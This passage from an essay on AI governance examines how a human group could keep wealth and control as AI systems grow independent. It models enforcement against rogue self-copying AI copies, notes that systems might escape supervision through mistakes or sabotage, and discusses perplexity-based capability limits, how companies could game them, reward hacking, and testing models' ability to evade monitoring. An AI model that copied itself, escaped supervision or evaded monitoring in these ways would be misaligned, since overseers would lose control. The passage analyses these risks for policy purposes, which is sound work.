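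Enforcement could work without catching every rogue copy. Suppose each one can pay for one more copy every month. If inspectors then shut down 60 percent of all rogue copies each month, 1,000 copies fall to about 70 in a year. If they shut down only 40 percent, the 1,000 grow to about 8,900. Inspectors have to shut down more than half each month to reduce the number, and that threshold rises with the speed of copying. If each copy could pay for three more a month, they would have to shut down over three quarters.

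People could also evade the rule by putting a human's name on the paperwork. For example, an AI-run foundation that reinvests everything forever might count as acting for its dead founder. To prevent this, the rule would have to require a living person who can redirect the system and isn't just a front. But a strict version would also outlaw a trust whose AI managers follow instructions that no living member can change. The members would need either an exemption for trusts that pay people or a trust they could amend.

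The rule would also have to apply everywhere, since one permissive country could host a growing population of independent systems. Even a worldwide rule might only work temporarily, because some systems would probably escape eventually through mistakes, sabotage or a gradual loosening of supervision. People could use the time to upload themselves or merge with machines and become competitive again. That might save the members' descendants, but under Moravec's rules those descendants would no longer belong to the group.

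### Limits on how capable AI may become

Limiting the machines' abilities would address a different problem, that the members might become unable to understand or restrain the machines. In November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the permitted gap between AI and people to widen only as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, with developers demonstrating adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

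This would help the members keep control and could slow a dangerous rival. By itself, it wouldn't protect their share of wealth, because machines of limited ability can still multiply and save more than people do.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They do suggest a yardstick, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it the week before. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

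The loss comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, replied to Altman and Brockman's post four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for solving problems. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

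| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that banned any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored much higher. The rule could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems because a badly designed reward can teach a system to chase its score. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates from publicly available models that capability at a fixed perplexity still rises about half as fast as at the frontier. If that held for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure of, the rule could slow progress by about half at most.

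Companies could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because it gives zero probability to something that occurs in ordinary text, its perplexity is infinite, and it would satisfy any limit. Inspectors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. A company could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and capabilities could then jump as soon as the limit was relaxed or someone stole the methods.

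Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party enforced it, because companies could amend a flawed standard as its faults appeared. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of their ability to evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside the companies. That seems right, and it means that, for the members, a lasting limit would depend less on choosing the correct number than on having an institution that could revise it faster than companies found ways around it. The definitions of terms such as "spending" and "acting for a human" in the other remedies would need the same continual revision.

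One country might be able to keep such a limit for a while even if others don't. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American advances. When the leader slows down, its followers have less to copy, so a leading group has some room to be cautious until a less cautious rival takes the lead.

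### Could a minority get these rules for itself?

Only the binding trust and the membership rules are fully within a minority's power. The other remedies require agreement or force, and people outside the group have little reason to sign a treaty that keeps them poor.

Force might be enough to establish the arrangement. Finnveden and colleagues describe a lasting institution founded by most of the world's economic and military powers, which need not represent most of its people. A small class of shareholders that owned nearly all the machines and weapons could set up such an institution for its own benefit. Finnveden and colleagues also argue that a dominant institution could cheaply watch everyone who might threaten it. But whoever ran the surveillance system could also use it against the shareholders, who would have no outside ally to appeal to.

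Exclusion also weakens the group's claim against its own machines. If the founding law denies most humans a share because the economy doesn't need them, the same reasoning applies to the members, who don't work either. Even if the machines never reason from that precedent, the excluded people would have good cause to support any state or AI system that offered them a better deal.

Including outsiders would be expensive at first and cheap later. If the group were 1 percent of humanity and paid everyone else $20,000 a year, it would cost about $160 trillion a year, more than the world now produces. If the world's wealth grew a hundredfold, the same payments would take about 0.4 percent of it each year, a fifth of the two-point handicap in the running example. But outsiders' support is most valuable to the group early on, while armies, elections and factories still depend on them, and a promise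 to pay them decades later may not persuade them. Giving them shares at the start would be more credible, because the shares would gain value as the economy grew, though the group would own less from the beginning.

If the group is all of humanity, only machines could be excluded, and people could agree on the rules before AI systems had any power to object. But Bostrom counts some uploads as eudaemonic, so they would have the same claim to his subsidies as humans. A singleton that paid only biological humans would therefore need a different justification from Bostrom's. If it followed his, it would have to limit copying or share the subsidy among ever more uploads.
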